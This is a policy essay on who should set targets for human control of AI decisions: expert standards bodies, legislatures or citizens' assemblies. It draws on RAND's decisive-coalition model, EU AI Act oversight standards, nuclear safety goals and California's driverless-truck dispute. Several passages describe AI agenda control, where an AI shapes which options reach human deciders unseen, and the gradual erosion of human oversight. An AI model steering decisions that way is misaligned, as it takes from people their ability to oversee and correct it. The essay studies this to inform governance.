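# Who should set targets for human control of AI: expert bodies, legislatures or citizens' assemblies

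## What is a human-control target, and what has to be decided to set one?

A human-control target defines how much say people should keep over a kind of decision that AI systems could also make. Examples are "a doctor approves every prescription", "at least two members of a parole panel are human", and "the grid controller may not cut power to a hospital without a person's approval". Some targets include a number and others are plain rules, but all set a level of human control that an institution should keep or reach. Somebody has to choose that level, whether a standards committee or regulator, an elected legislature, or a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery from among residents.

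Much of the interest in such targets comes from a worry about slow change. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. On their account, these institutions have served human interests mainly because they could not run without human participation. Once AI does the work better or more cheaply, decision-makers at every level come under pressure to use fewer people, and those who resist lose out to those who don't. The pressures also reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on shaping law and public opinion, which lets them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible.

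This forecast is based on incentives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress, and points to one in which AI systems end up running society without people ever challenging them. The criticism seems fair, but if anything it supports setting targets, because a society that sets and enforces one is making such a challenge.

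### Baselines and targets

If influence is slipping away slowly, the obvious response is to measure it and compare the result with a baseline, meaning a past or present level of human control. Suppose that people made 90% of a bank's lending decisions in 2020 and make 40% of them today. The fall is a fact about the bank. Whether 40% is too little is a separate question, and no amount of extra data on the trend will answer it. (Perhaps 90% was too much. Loan officers with wide discretion have not always used it fairly.)

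Older safety industries set limits that don't change with the previous year's accident record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Developers of the most capable AI models more often use marginal risk, the difference between a new system's risk and some baseline. They disagree about whether that baseline should be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. The danger is that total risk keeps rising through increases that each look small.

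Human control could decline in the same way. A rule might forbid any institution to lose more than 5% of its human control in a year, measured against the year before. An institution that lost exactly 5% every year would pass every review, yet after 14 years it would have less than half of the human control it started with.

A baseline can become a target if somebody adopts it as one. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle that a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. The equivalent here would be "no less human control than in 2025", which would avoid an argument about the ideal level. But adopting it still means choosing 2025 as the baseline year and judging that year's level of control good enough.

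Research might narrow the choice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats Kulveit and colleagues' priority of finding the tipping points beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised. It adds that, even for military systems alone, the field still needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Finding a tipping point would be a strong reason to keep every target above it, though how far above would depend on how much risk people are willing to take.

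### The RAND model

The most developed attempt at the measuring part comes from RAND, a US policy research nonprofit. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) starts from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual views into collective decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group of deciders that can settle an outcome if its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to settle the outcome.

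Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions describes which groups in an institution can settle a decision. Minimal coalition size is the smallest number of deciders who can do so. The composition of minimal coalitions shows how many of those deciders are human and how many are AI systems. Because the metrics need only a decision process with identifiable deciders, they argue that institutions in very different domains can use them and compare the results over time.

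A small panel shows how this works. Three humans and two AI systems vote on proposals, and a proposal passes with three votes of five. There are ten ways to pick three members out of five, so there are ten minimal coalitions:

- one consists of all three humans
- six consist of two humans and one AI system
- three consist of one human and both AI systems

One possible target is at least two humans in every decisive coalition. This rules out the last three coalitions, in which one human and both AI systems outvote the other two humans. Coalitions of four or five members already contain at least two humans. Under this target, any two humans can therefore stop a proposal if they both oppose it.

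Whether this target is strict or lax depends on the panel's history. If the panel used to have three human members deciding by majority, and the AI systems joined later, every decisive coalition used to contain at least two humans, and the target only restores that minimum. If it used to have five human members and the AI systems took two of their seats, every decisive coalition used to contain at least three humans, so the same target allows less human control than before.

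The two histories also illustrate two of the three pathways by which, in Moon and Boudreaux's model, AI erodes human agency. Adding AI members beside the humans is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain deciding power and change the make-up of the decisive groups. Removing human members is human disenfranchisement, and replacing people with AI systems does both at once. The third pathway is AI agenda control, in which an AI system shapes which options reach the human deciders. If the two AI systems gave up their votes and drew up the shortlist instead, every coalition on the panel would be entirely human and the two-human target would be met, but the humans might have less influence than before. Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls this the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people never learn of the options that the AI left out. Moon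 and Boudreaux therefore want evaluations to track who shapes the alternatives as well as who votes on them.

Their model has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be one AI system or one human, so counting coalitions without looking at who is in them gives a poor picture of human control.

Moon and Boudreaux therefore come close to calling for targets. They say policymakers should consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes domains, including democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. They add that these thresholds should reflect each domain's need for legitimacy and reversibility. They don't propose a number for any domain, and their model seems unable to produce one.

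### What the arithmetic leaves open

The panel could meet the two-human target under several voting rules. The table compares three of them with the original rule, counting results over the 32 possible patterns of yes and no votes among the five members.

| Rule for approving a proposal | Minimal coalitions that can approve | Fewest humans in a coalition that can approve | Fewest humans in a coalition that can refuse | Patterns that end in approval |
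|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three votes | 10 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Three votes, at least two of them human | 7 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Any four votes | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Any two human votes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

The figures in the table are all measurements, so anyone who counts correctly will get the same ones, whatever they think about AI. Choosing between the rows requires a value judgement, and so did writing the target.

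Setting a target requires deciding which decisions it covers. The target as worded covers decisive coalitions, which most readers would probably take to mean coalitions that can approve something. But on a parole panel, a refusal keeps a person in prison. Under the rule of three votes with at least two human ones, one human and both AI systems can still block a release that the other two humans want. Under the four-vote rule, the two AI systems can block a release that all three humans want. If the target also covers refusals, and every vote has to end one way or the other, only one rule meets it. At least two of the three humans will always be on the same side, and that side must win, so the AI systems' votes never matter. The choice between the narrow and broad readings therefore determines whether the AI systems have any real vote, and it can't be made by mathematics.

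The same question comes up between domains, where somebody has to decide whether hiring or lending belongs with military targeting on the high-stakes list. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which uses a scale of effective human agency from 0 to 1, states that any such assessment involves normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests are represented. A score on that scale also doesn't show how influence is spread among people, so the two humans on the panel count as two even if both work for the company that sells the AI systems.

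Setting a target also requires choosing a number, and social choice theory can help with the form of the rule but may leave the number open. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how a society might decide which options to permit, including which actions an automated energy grid may take without human approval. They prove that if a rule decides on each option independently of the others, treats identical options alike, treats voters alike and never penalises an option for gaining approval, then it must be a threshold rule: an option passes if at least some fixed share of people approve of it. The proof does not determine that share, which they say depends on the application, with 90% support suiting some settings and 40% being enough in others.

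They also show why a single approval percentage may not be enough. A 70% approval rate is the same whether the other 30% are scattered objectors or a cohesive group who all regard the option as among the worst available. Their remedy, roughly, is to give a group blocking power in proportion to its size, so that a cohesive fifth of the voters could rule out up to the fifth of the options it finds most harmful. A target that only counts people, such as "at least two humans", would miss whether the objectors form such a group.

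The last thing to decide is what losses to accept in exchange for human control. Changing the rule from any three votes to three votes with at least two from humans removes 3 of the 16 voting patterns that end in approval, and requiring four votes removes 10. These counts don't predict how often each pattern would occur. Two AI systems built on the same model would probably vote together much more often than the table allows for, and the loss in practice depends on how good each member's judgement is. If the panel reads medical scans and the AI systems are more accurate than the doctors, some of the outcomes that the target forbids are ones in which the outvoted doctors were wrong. A trial could estimate how many extra missed diagnoses the target causes, but not how many are worth accepting so that doctors keep their say.

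Measuring human participation is easily confused with judging how much is enough. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that organisations such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, could include coalition composition as a measurable dimension of AI risk. They address their minimum requirements to policymakers. The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary in an advocacy outlet, calls for NIST to establish enforceable minimum thresholds for human participation and presents this as RAND's recommendation. NIST would then decide how many humans are enough as well as measure coalitions. There may be a case for giving it that power, but the case would have to rest on more than its skill at measurement.

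### Use, head counts and control

A more basic objection is that a target may measure the wrong thing. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online forum post, argues that many proposals for tracking disempowerment fail to separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone has AI write all of their code, the human share of coding falls to zero, yet programmers may be getting more of what they want than ever. In that case, a target that capped AI's share of coding would hinder programmers without protecting anyone.

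The best evidence on this point comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The researchers looked for signs that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs about reality, to value judgements that were not their own, or to actions at odds with their values. The most common severe risk, distortion of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. The researchers also argue that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. For example, a navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered as they use the term.

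Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, whose own product it covers. The study rates the potential for harm within single chats, so it cannot show whether people are losing their place in institutions, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. (Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both papers and treat the two problems as distinct but connected.) The study does support the narrower claim that the amount of AI use is a bad proxy for disempowerment. It also found that users gave above-average ratings to the conversations with more disempowering potential, so satisfaction surveys would be an unreliable basis for a target too.

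A target on deciders, like the two-human rule, avoids the coding problem because it concerns who can settle a matter, not how much AI they used. But it can be met without real human control, since two humans who approve whatever the AI systems recommend still satisfy it. Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that extended use of AI systems wears down the mental capacities that oversight requires, and that the current design of AI agents makes this worse.

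To check for this, the forum post proposes sending overseers planted cases that they should flag and seeing whether they do. A reader replied that such tests would catch expected failures but miss institutional ones, such as an overseer who spots a problem but keeps quiet for fear of liability. Boudreaux would track how often humans override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. These measures are all ambiguous too. A falling override rate, for example, might mean that people have stopped thinking or that the AI has stopped making mistakes.

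A better target for the panel might therefore require at least two humans in every decisive coalition, each with an hour per case and each catching nine out of ten planted errors. This is closer to what people mean by control, but someone also has to choose the time per case and the share of errors each human must catch.

### Three routes and three tests

At present, companies often choose the targets themselves. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts how the United States has historically set safety thresholds for critical systems, through elected representatives, regulators and expert consensus, with AI developers' current efforts to set their own. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey of AI experts in which 51–78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. The survey was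 about risk limits, not human control, but the same concern applies because a firm that sells automation has an interest in how many humans its customers must keep.

Three kinds of third party could set the target. Expert bodies (standards bodies, regulators or appointed specialists) could write it, as European standards bodies are doing with a draft standard on human oversight. Elected legislatures could put it into law, sometimes leaving the details to another body. Citizens' assemblies, made up of residents chosen by lot, could hear evidence, deliberate and recommend a target, which in most cases another institution must then adopt.

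Three tests can be used to compare expert bodies, legislatures and citizens' assemblies. One is legitimacy, the right to have a decision accepted, even by those who disagree with it. Legitimacy differs from popularity, because people may go along with a target that nobody had the right to impose, or reject one that came from a proper source. Theories differ on where this right comes from. Dong and colleagues, for example, assume that it depends on how well the outcome represents and respects the input of the people it affects.

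Resistance to capture is the ability to withstand regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the body that governs it toward the industry's own interests. Companies can lobby over the number in a target, but the definitions may be easier to influence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that companies may game thresholds and definitions to lighten their regulatory burden. For the panel, a vendor could leave the "at least two humans" requirement unchanged but get the AI systems' votes reclassified as advice, or the panel's decisions reclassified as routine.

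The ability to revise means being able to raise or lower a target as AI or the evidence about it changes. It may depend on a review trigger, which is a date or measured event, such as a halving of the panel's override rate within a year, that requires the setter to reconsider the target. Speed matters more here than in most regulation if Boudreaux is right about how control becomes hard to recover. By the time a slow body raises its target, the people who used to make the decisions may have lost the skill, and AI systems may be part of so many procedures that removing them would cost more than anyone will pay.

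## How do standards bodies and regulators set a target?

Expert bodies in the European Union are making the most advanced attempt to write rules for human control of AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. A system is high-risk if it falls within one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment and law enforcement, or if it is part of a product that already needs outside safety certification, such as an MRI scanner.

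Under Article 14, overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. But apart from a two-person check on some biometric identifications, the article sets no numerical requirements, such as how many people should oversee a hiring tool or how many of its decisions they should look at.

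Legislators left this open on purpose. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that EU product law states only "essential requirements", meaning results to achieve or risks to address, and leaves the technical detail mostly to standards. The standards writers still have some time, because the oversight duties for the eight listed areas now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

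### From legal duty to harmonised standard

The European Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which names the legal provisions that need standards and sets target dates. For the AI Act, it adopted the request in May 2023 and addressed it to CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The request covers ten areas, including human oversight.

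CEN and CENELEC draft the standards through Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they set up in 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies and write the text in working groups. The key verbs have fixed meanings, which Bisconti and Galisai (2026) list in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*: "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If the wording were that a person *shall* review every rejected job application, a company following the standard would have to arrange the review. If the wording were *should*, the company could skip the review and still claim to have followed the standard.

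An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act that they are supposed to satisfy. Consultants appointed by the Commission check the match, normally within 35 days according to CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)*. Commission officials also attend the committee's meetings, but they don't draft. (In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman called for more openness about this stage.)

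The national bodies then have 12 weeks to comment and vote on the draft in an enquiry. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, 17 partner and liaison organisations, including trade union and consumer groups, can also comment. A draft passes if enough countries support it and those countries represent enough people.

A draft can fail at this point. In January 2026 the national bodies voted on a draft standard for quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the Act. The draft missed both thresholds and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee revised the text, and CEN and CENELEC approved it in July.

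Finally, the European Commission reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. It did this for the quality-management standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Citation makes the document a harmonised standard and gives those who follow it a presumption of conformity. The Commission says public authorities must then prove that the system does not comply.

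Companies can show compliance without using harmonised standards, but most will probably want the presumption of conformity that comes with them. For most high-risk systems, the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) assesses its own compliance. A cited standard is therefore likely to be the main document a provider consults when deciding how much human oversight to build in.

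### The draft on human oversight

The human-oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. In early 2026, Part 1 of the series covered human oversight along with logging and transparency. By July 2026, human oversight had its own part, Part 3. Older guidance therefore refers to Part 1, including AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), the Spanish AI regulator's advice to companies until the standards are ready.

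The German standards institute, DIN, published the English text on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the draft at €105.20 and up, with the contents list free. The British standards body, BSI, has a web page with a link to read and comment on the draft, and the page shows four comments. That is few for a document that could affect how much say people keep over hiring and policing across the EU, although the page doesn't show comments sent through other national bodies.

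BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a document with terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The document isn't specific to any sector, so the same text has to work for an exam-marking tool and a system that assesses benefit claims.

According to DIN's contents list, the draft starts from risk management. The provider identifies scenarios in which something could go wrong, considers how quickly somebody would have to react, and selects and documents oversight measures. These measures fall into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Other headings cover cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, overload of the overseers, tests for automation bias, and the functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse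 an output or move the system to a safe state.

The choice among the three categories could greatly affect how many decisions people review. Suppose an employer puts 10,000 job applications through a screening tool. Under retrospective review, a recruiter might check 200 of the tool's decisions (2%) a month later. Under alert-triggered intervention, the recruiter might see the 500 applications (5%) that the tool flagged as doubtful. Under continuous monitoring, the recruiter might follow all 10,000 as the tool handles them. The headings give no minimum share of decisions to review, minimum number of overseers or default category for hiring.

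A clause could contain a number that its heading doesn't mention. The clause on reaction time might, and so might the clause that limits the risk left over when a provider passes oversight duties to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. But the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house research service, said to expect a process without a fixed level. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, its 2024 brief, said that it may be impossible to prescribe oversight measures for every AI system in advance. It called for standards to set clear requirements for how providers select, implement and test their measures.

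The draft's headings are most specific on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). They cover technical barriers to using unreviewed matches, and the reviewers' competence and independence from each other. This is also the only area where the Act itself specifies how many reviewers are needed. The standards writers seem able to add a lot of detail once somebody else has chosen the level of human control.

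### Why the level stays open

One reason for leaving the level open is that AI has many uses. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard covering all sectors can't set meaningful performance thresholds, because tolerance for error depends on the setting. A miss rate that is acceptable for harmful posts in content moderation would be unacceptable for medical diagnoses. They propose a second layer of standards for particular uses. For example, a standard for clinical decision support could take its test methods from the general standard and add its own minimum levels. This would narrow the question, but the people writing the clinical standard would still have to decide how many missed diagnoses are tolerable.

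It is also hard to decide how much detail to require. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers turning Article 14 into a checklist and finds no natural place to stop adding detail. A checklist could specify the overseer's skills or the longest time a person may spend on oversight without a break, and each item could always be more specific.

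More fundamentally, the committee would have to settle a dispute about values. JTC 21's official remit, as reproduced in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, does include underpinning EU "legislation, policies, principles, and values". *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) describes the resulting dilemma for the Act's rules on biased data. Standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer the value questions themselves, but they may never find consensus among groups with opposed interests. The paper notes that the technical documents on bias available by 2025 avoided addressing the issue directly.

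The voting rules probably also favour general requirements over specific targets. If a draft standard set a minimum of two human overseers for hiring tools, every national body would have something specific to object to. A union and a software company can both accept a requirement to select and justify suitable oversight, each expecting a different result.

For example, Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that a provider has to make four choices before it can claim to comply: which measures of performance to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and what score is good enough. Their running example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Because melanoma is rare, a program that never reports it can be right almost all the time.

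Some invented figures make the point. Suppose that 10,000 people use the software and 20 of them have melanoma.

| Program | Melanomas found | Melanomas missed | False alarms | Share of answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no melanoma" | 0 | 20 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Flags 498 people | 18 | 2 | 480 | 95.2% |

The useless program has the higher accuracy score. To prefer the second, somebody has to decide how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. If one missed melanoma counts as much as *U* false alarms, the first program's errors add up to 20*U* and the second's to 2*U* + 480, so the second is better when *U* is above about 27. Most people would surely set *U* far higher, but if the programs were closer in quality, the answer could depend on its exact value. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that even using such a factor is ethically contested, because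 it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

They expect the coming standard on accuracy to help providers follow a procedure but to leave these value judgements to the providers and, in the end, to the authorities that enforce the Act. They cite the lack of scientific agreement on acceptable error rates and the general tendency in EU standardisation to avoid hard normative questions.

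Setting a target for human oversight seems harder than setting one for accuracy. Accuracy has established measures, and everybody wants fewer errors of both kinds. There is no agreed unit for oversight, and people may want to keep a say in some decisions even when the AI makes fewer mistakes than they do. If a committee can't agree on how many melanomas a program may miss, it is unlikely to agree on how many hiring decisions a program may make alone.

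So the provider chooses the level. It must document its reasons, and an authority can challenge them. But if the final standard prescribes only a process, and the Commission cites it, a provider that follows the process will be presumed to comply with the Act. An authority that thinks 2% review is too little would then have to show that the Act, which sets no figure, requires more.

### A regulator that chose a number

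Expert bodies don't always leave the level open. In August 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear power plants, published a policy statement called *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants*. It began with two goals in words. People near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other viable ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives followed:

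- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from other accidents.
- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Applying these percentages to the background risks gave absolute limits. About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the first objective allowed a reactor to add a yearly risk of about 5 in 10 million. About 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the second allowed about 2 in a million.

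The process took more than five years. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain how it traded safety against cost. In 1981 the NRC held two workshops, one on general issues and one on a draft set of goals, with participants from industry, public interest groups, universities and elsewhere. It published a proposal for public comment in February 1982, issued a revision in March 1983, and tested that version for two years before settling on the final text. Anyone could send comments, but the NRC chose the workshop participants for their knowledge and range of views. It didn't ask a representative sample of people living near reactors what risk they would accept.

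The NRC set the 0.1% by judgment rather than calculation. It argued that a ratio this low would give people living or working near a plant no special reason for concern, and said that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The number was therefore a cautious interpretation of "significant", and the commissioners could have defended 0.05% or 0.2% with much the same argument.

The form of the objective also involved value choices. It limits the risk to an average person regardless of how many people live nearby. A plant exactly at the cancer limit would cause about one death in 500 years if 1,000 people lived within ten miles, and about two deaths every year if a million did, but it would meet the objective in both cases. Someone who cares mainly about total deaths would have written a different rule.

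The NRC had an easier job than JTC 21. It regulated one industry, and it could state the main harm in deaths and compare it with risks that people already lived with. Human control has no such measure yet, though Moon and Boudreaux's count of the humans in a decisive coalition might become one. The NRC also used its objectives to guide its own rules, not as conditions that each plant had to meet to keep its licence, so less depended on the precise figure it chose. And its commissioners had a stronger claim to make value judgements than a technical committee has, because the president appointed them, the Senate confirmed them and Congress had given them their powers.

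The NRC's counterpart for AI would probably be a sector regulator, such as a medicines agency or a banking supervisor, that sets a minimum level of human control for one kind of decision. It could copy the NRC's method of stating the goal in words, publishing a number with the reasons for it, and testing the number before adopting it.

### The argument from expertise

One argument for having experts set targets is that they know how oversight works in practice. If a rule required a person to approve every card payment, a reviewer trying to keep up would end up approving everything, because payment systems decide in a fraction of a second. People who study oversight know roughly how long a reviewer needs for a case and how automation bias develops, and they can tell whether a stop button would work in time. A target set without that knowledge may demand something impossible or, perhaps worse,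 something easy that achieves nothing.

Experts can also apply one method to many cases. Bisconti and Galisai point out that without standards, every provider would invent its own way to prove that its system complies, and assessors would struggle to compare the results. The NRC's goals worked similarly within one industry. The agency later used them to derive a working limit that engineers could apply at any plant, under which severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

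Another advantage of committees and agencies is that they keep their records and much of their staff through changes of government, so they can learn whether an old target worked. The NRC was still using its 1986 safety goals decades later. An elected assembly can lose interest in a subject after one vote, and a citizens' panel usually disbands once it has reported.

All of this supports giving experts a large part in the work, but it doesn't show that they should choose the level. An engineer can estimate that a second human reviewer would prevent 30 wrongful job rejections a year and cost €200,000. But the estimate doesn't settle whether the reviewer is worth the money, or whether applicants have a claim to a human decision even if the reviewer prevents no errors. On these questions, the engineer's opinion has no more authority than an applicant's. Davis and Schmidt make a related complaint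 that the Act outsources difficult normative questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical.

A defender of experts could answer that the two kinds of question can't be separated so neatly. In the melanoma example, choosing a measure of accuracy already involves deciding how bad a missed cancer is. If technical work involves value judgements throughout, no legislature or citizens' panel could make all of them, so experts will inevitably make some. This seems right, and it is a good reason to doubt any plan in which the public picks the values and the experts merely carry them out. Experts should therefore write down the smaller judgements they make, so that others can find and dispute them. But the argument doesn't give them a better claim to make the largest ones, such as whether people or AI systems should have the last word on a parole decision.

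The more practical defence of letting experts choose is that, under the AI Act as it is developing, the company selling the system will often choose if they don't. A regulator that names a number, gives its reasons and takes comments has many advantages over this, even if its expertise can't fully justify the number. Davis and Schmidt concede that it is easier to criticise lawmakers for deferring to standards bodies than to find another solution within the EU's chosen framework. The legislature could have put more of the numbers in the Act itself, as it did for biometric identification.

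## How do legislatures set a target?

A legislature can write the required level of human control into law, impose a general duty and leave the level to somebody else, or order a regulator to make rules by a certain date. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets both a fixed level and a general duty. California's Legislature ordered the state's vehicle regulator to write rules for self-driving vehicles by 2015. The Legislature later clashed with the governor over whether that regulator should decide when a heavy truck may operate without a person on board.

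### A level written into law

Article 14(5) of the AI Act applies to remote biometric identification. Suppose a stadium's cameras compare visitors' faces with photographs of banned fans. Under the wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law that includes the 2026 amendments, the stadium may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Either of them can therefore stop the stadium from turning a visitor away.

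In RAND's terms, every coalition that can act on a match includes at least two humans. But the reviewers see only the matches the system reports. If it fails to recognise a banned fan, nobody checks that result. The system therefore still determines whom the staff look at, which Moon and Boudreaux would call agenda control.

In the preamble to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the legislators justify the rule by the significant consequences of a wrong match. They also allow both reviewers to work for the same organisation, and one of them to be the person operating the system.

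That concession could matter a lot. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would let through about 10 out of 1,000. If the second reviewer always copies the first, they would let through 100, the same as one reviewer alone. Copying would breach the requirement to verify separately, but an inspector would have trouble detecting it from two signatures.

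The Act also makes a large exception to the two-person requirement, which doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these settings can get someone arrested or turned back at a border, yet the rule may end up being stricter for stadiums and shops. The Act sets no other number for the excepted cases, so only the general duty in the rest of the article applies to them.

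A fixed number makes compliance easy to check on paper, and a company can't argue that one reviewer was enough in its circumstances. But like the other oversight duties for the Act's listed areas, this requirement doesn't apply until December 2027.

### A general duty

The rest of Article 14 requires effective oversight without fixing a level. It ties oversight to the system's risks and setting, and its wording leaves further room for judgement. Providers must build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must receive the listed abilities "as appropriate and proportionate".

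A benefits office that uses an AI system to assess claims could have a caseworker read every refusal before it goes out, or give one manager a dashboard and a stop button. The article clearly rules out a system that nobody can interrupt, and probably also overseers who know nothing about the system's limits. Whether the dashboard is enough or the office needs the caseworker depends on how standards writers, the provider and eventually the authorities read "proportionate".

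Whether the arrangement passes also depends on the test. The manager with the stop button might pass a checklist but fail a more expensive experiment on whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* considers both methods.

Legislators write this way for much the same reasons as standards committees. Both must cover many uses and win over people who disagree about the level. A general duty also seems more likely than a number to still apply after the technology changes.

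That last advantage may be smaller than it looks. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the EU proposed the Act in April 2021, before people widely used AI agents, which pursue complex goals over many steps with little supervision. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the chain has a distinct role. Agents fit all three assumptions badly. Gardhouse and colleagues judge the Act's oversight provisions ill-suited to systems designed to work largely on their own.

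They add that most of the Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and that an agent may not be one. So the meaning of "effective" may keep up with new technology while the list of systems it applies to does not. A company whose general-purpose agent handles its staff's purchasing might have no duty under Article 14.

### An order with a deadline

In 2012, California's Legislature passed a law ordering the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for autonomous vehicles, to adopt rules by 1 January 2015 for companies that wanted to go beyond testing. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024), a staff analysis of a later bill, describes the law's terms. Lawmakers let the department add any safety requirements it thought necessary for vehicles with no driver inside, but did not decide whether a vehicle needed a human driver.

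The California DMV missed the deadline by more than three years. Its list of milestones shows a first draft in December 2015, a formal proposal in March 2017 and final approval in February 2018.

The 2012 law prohibited commercial operation of driverless cars until the department had approved a company under the new rules, so companies could only test during the three-year delay. For a human-control target, this default probably matters more than the deadline. If the law had instead allowed driverless operation until the department restricted it, companies could have operated driverless cars commercially for those three years.

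The 2012 law also limited the department's grounds for refusing an application. The department must approve an application if it finds that the company has supplied the required information, done enough testing to show that its vehicles are safe, and met the regulations. It has no obvious power to refuse on the grounds that drivers would lose their jobs or that people would prefer a human driver.

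### The dispute over driverless trucks

The department's early rules excluded vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, because a heavy vehicle can do far more damage in a collision. In January 2023, the department held a public workshop on lifting that ban, and members of the state Assembly introduced AB 316, which would have required a human safety driver in heavy autonomous vehicles. The requirement would have lasted at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sponsored the bill. Driverless technology companies and business groups opposed it.

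California's AB 316 passed the Assembly 69 to 4 and the Senate 36 to 2, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2023). Its lead author, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, wanted the Legislature to block what she called a "profit-motivated drive to human-less trucking", as CCJ's *California driverless truck ban heads to state Senate* reported.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023) called it unnecessary because the 2012 law already gave the DMV enough authority. He noted that the department consults the highway patrol and federal safety officials, can suspend or revoke permits, and would write any truck rules through a public process. He also ordered the state's labour agency to develop recommendations on jobs. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, thanked him for letting "safety experts, not its politicians" regulate them, according to FleetOwner's *Newsom vetoes California’s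 anti-autonomous truck bill*.

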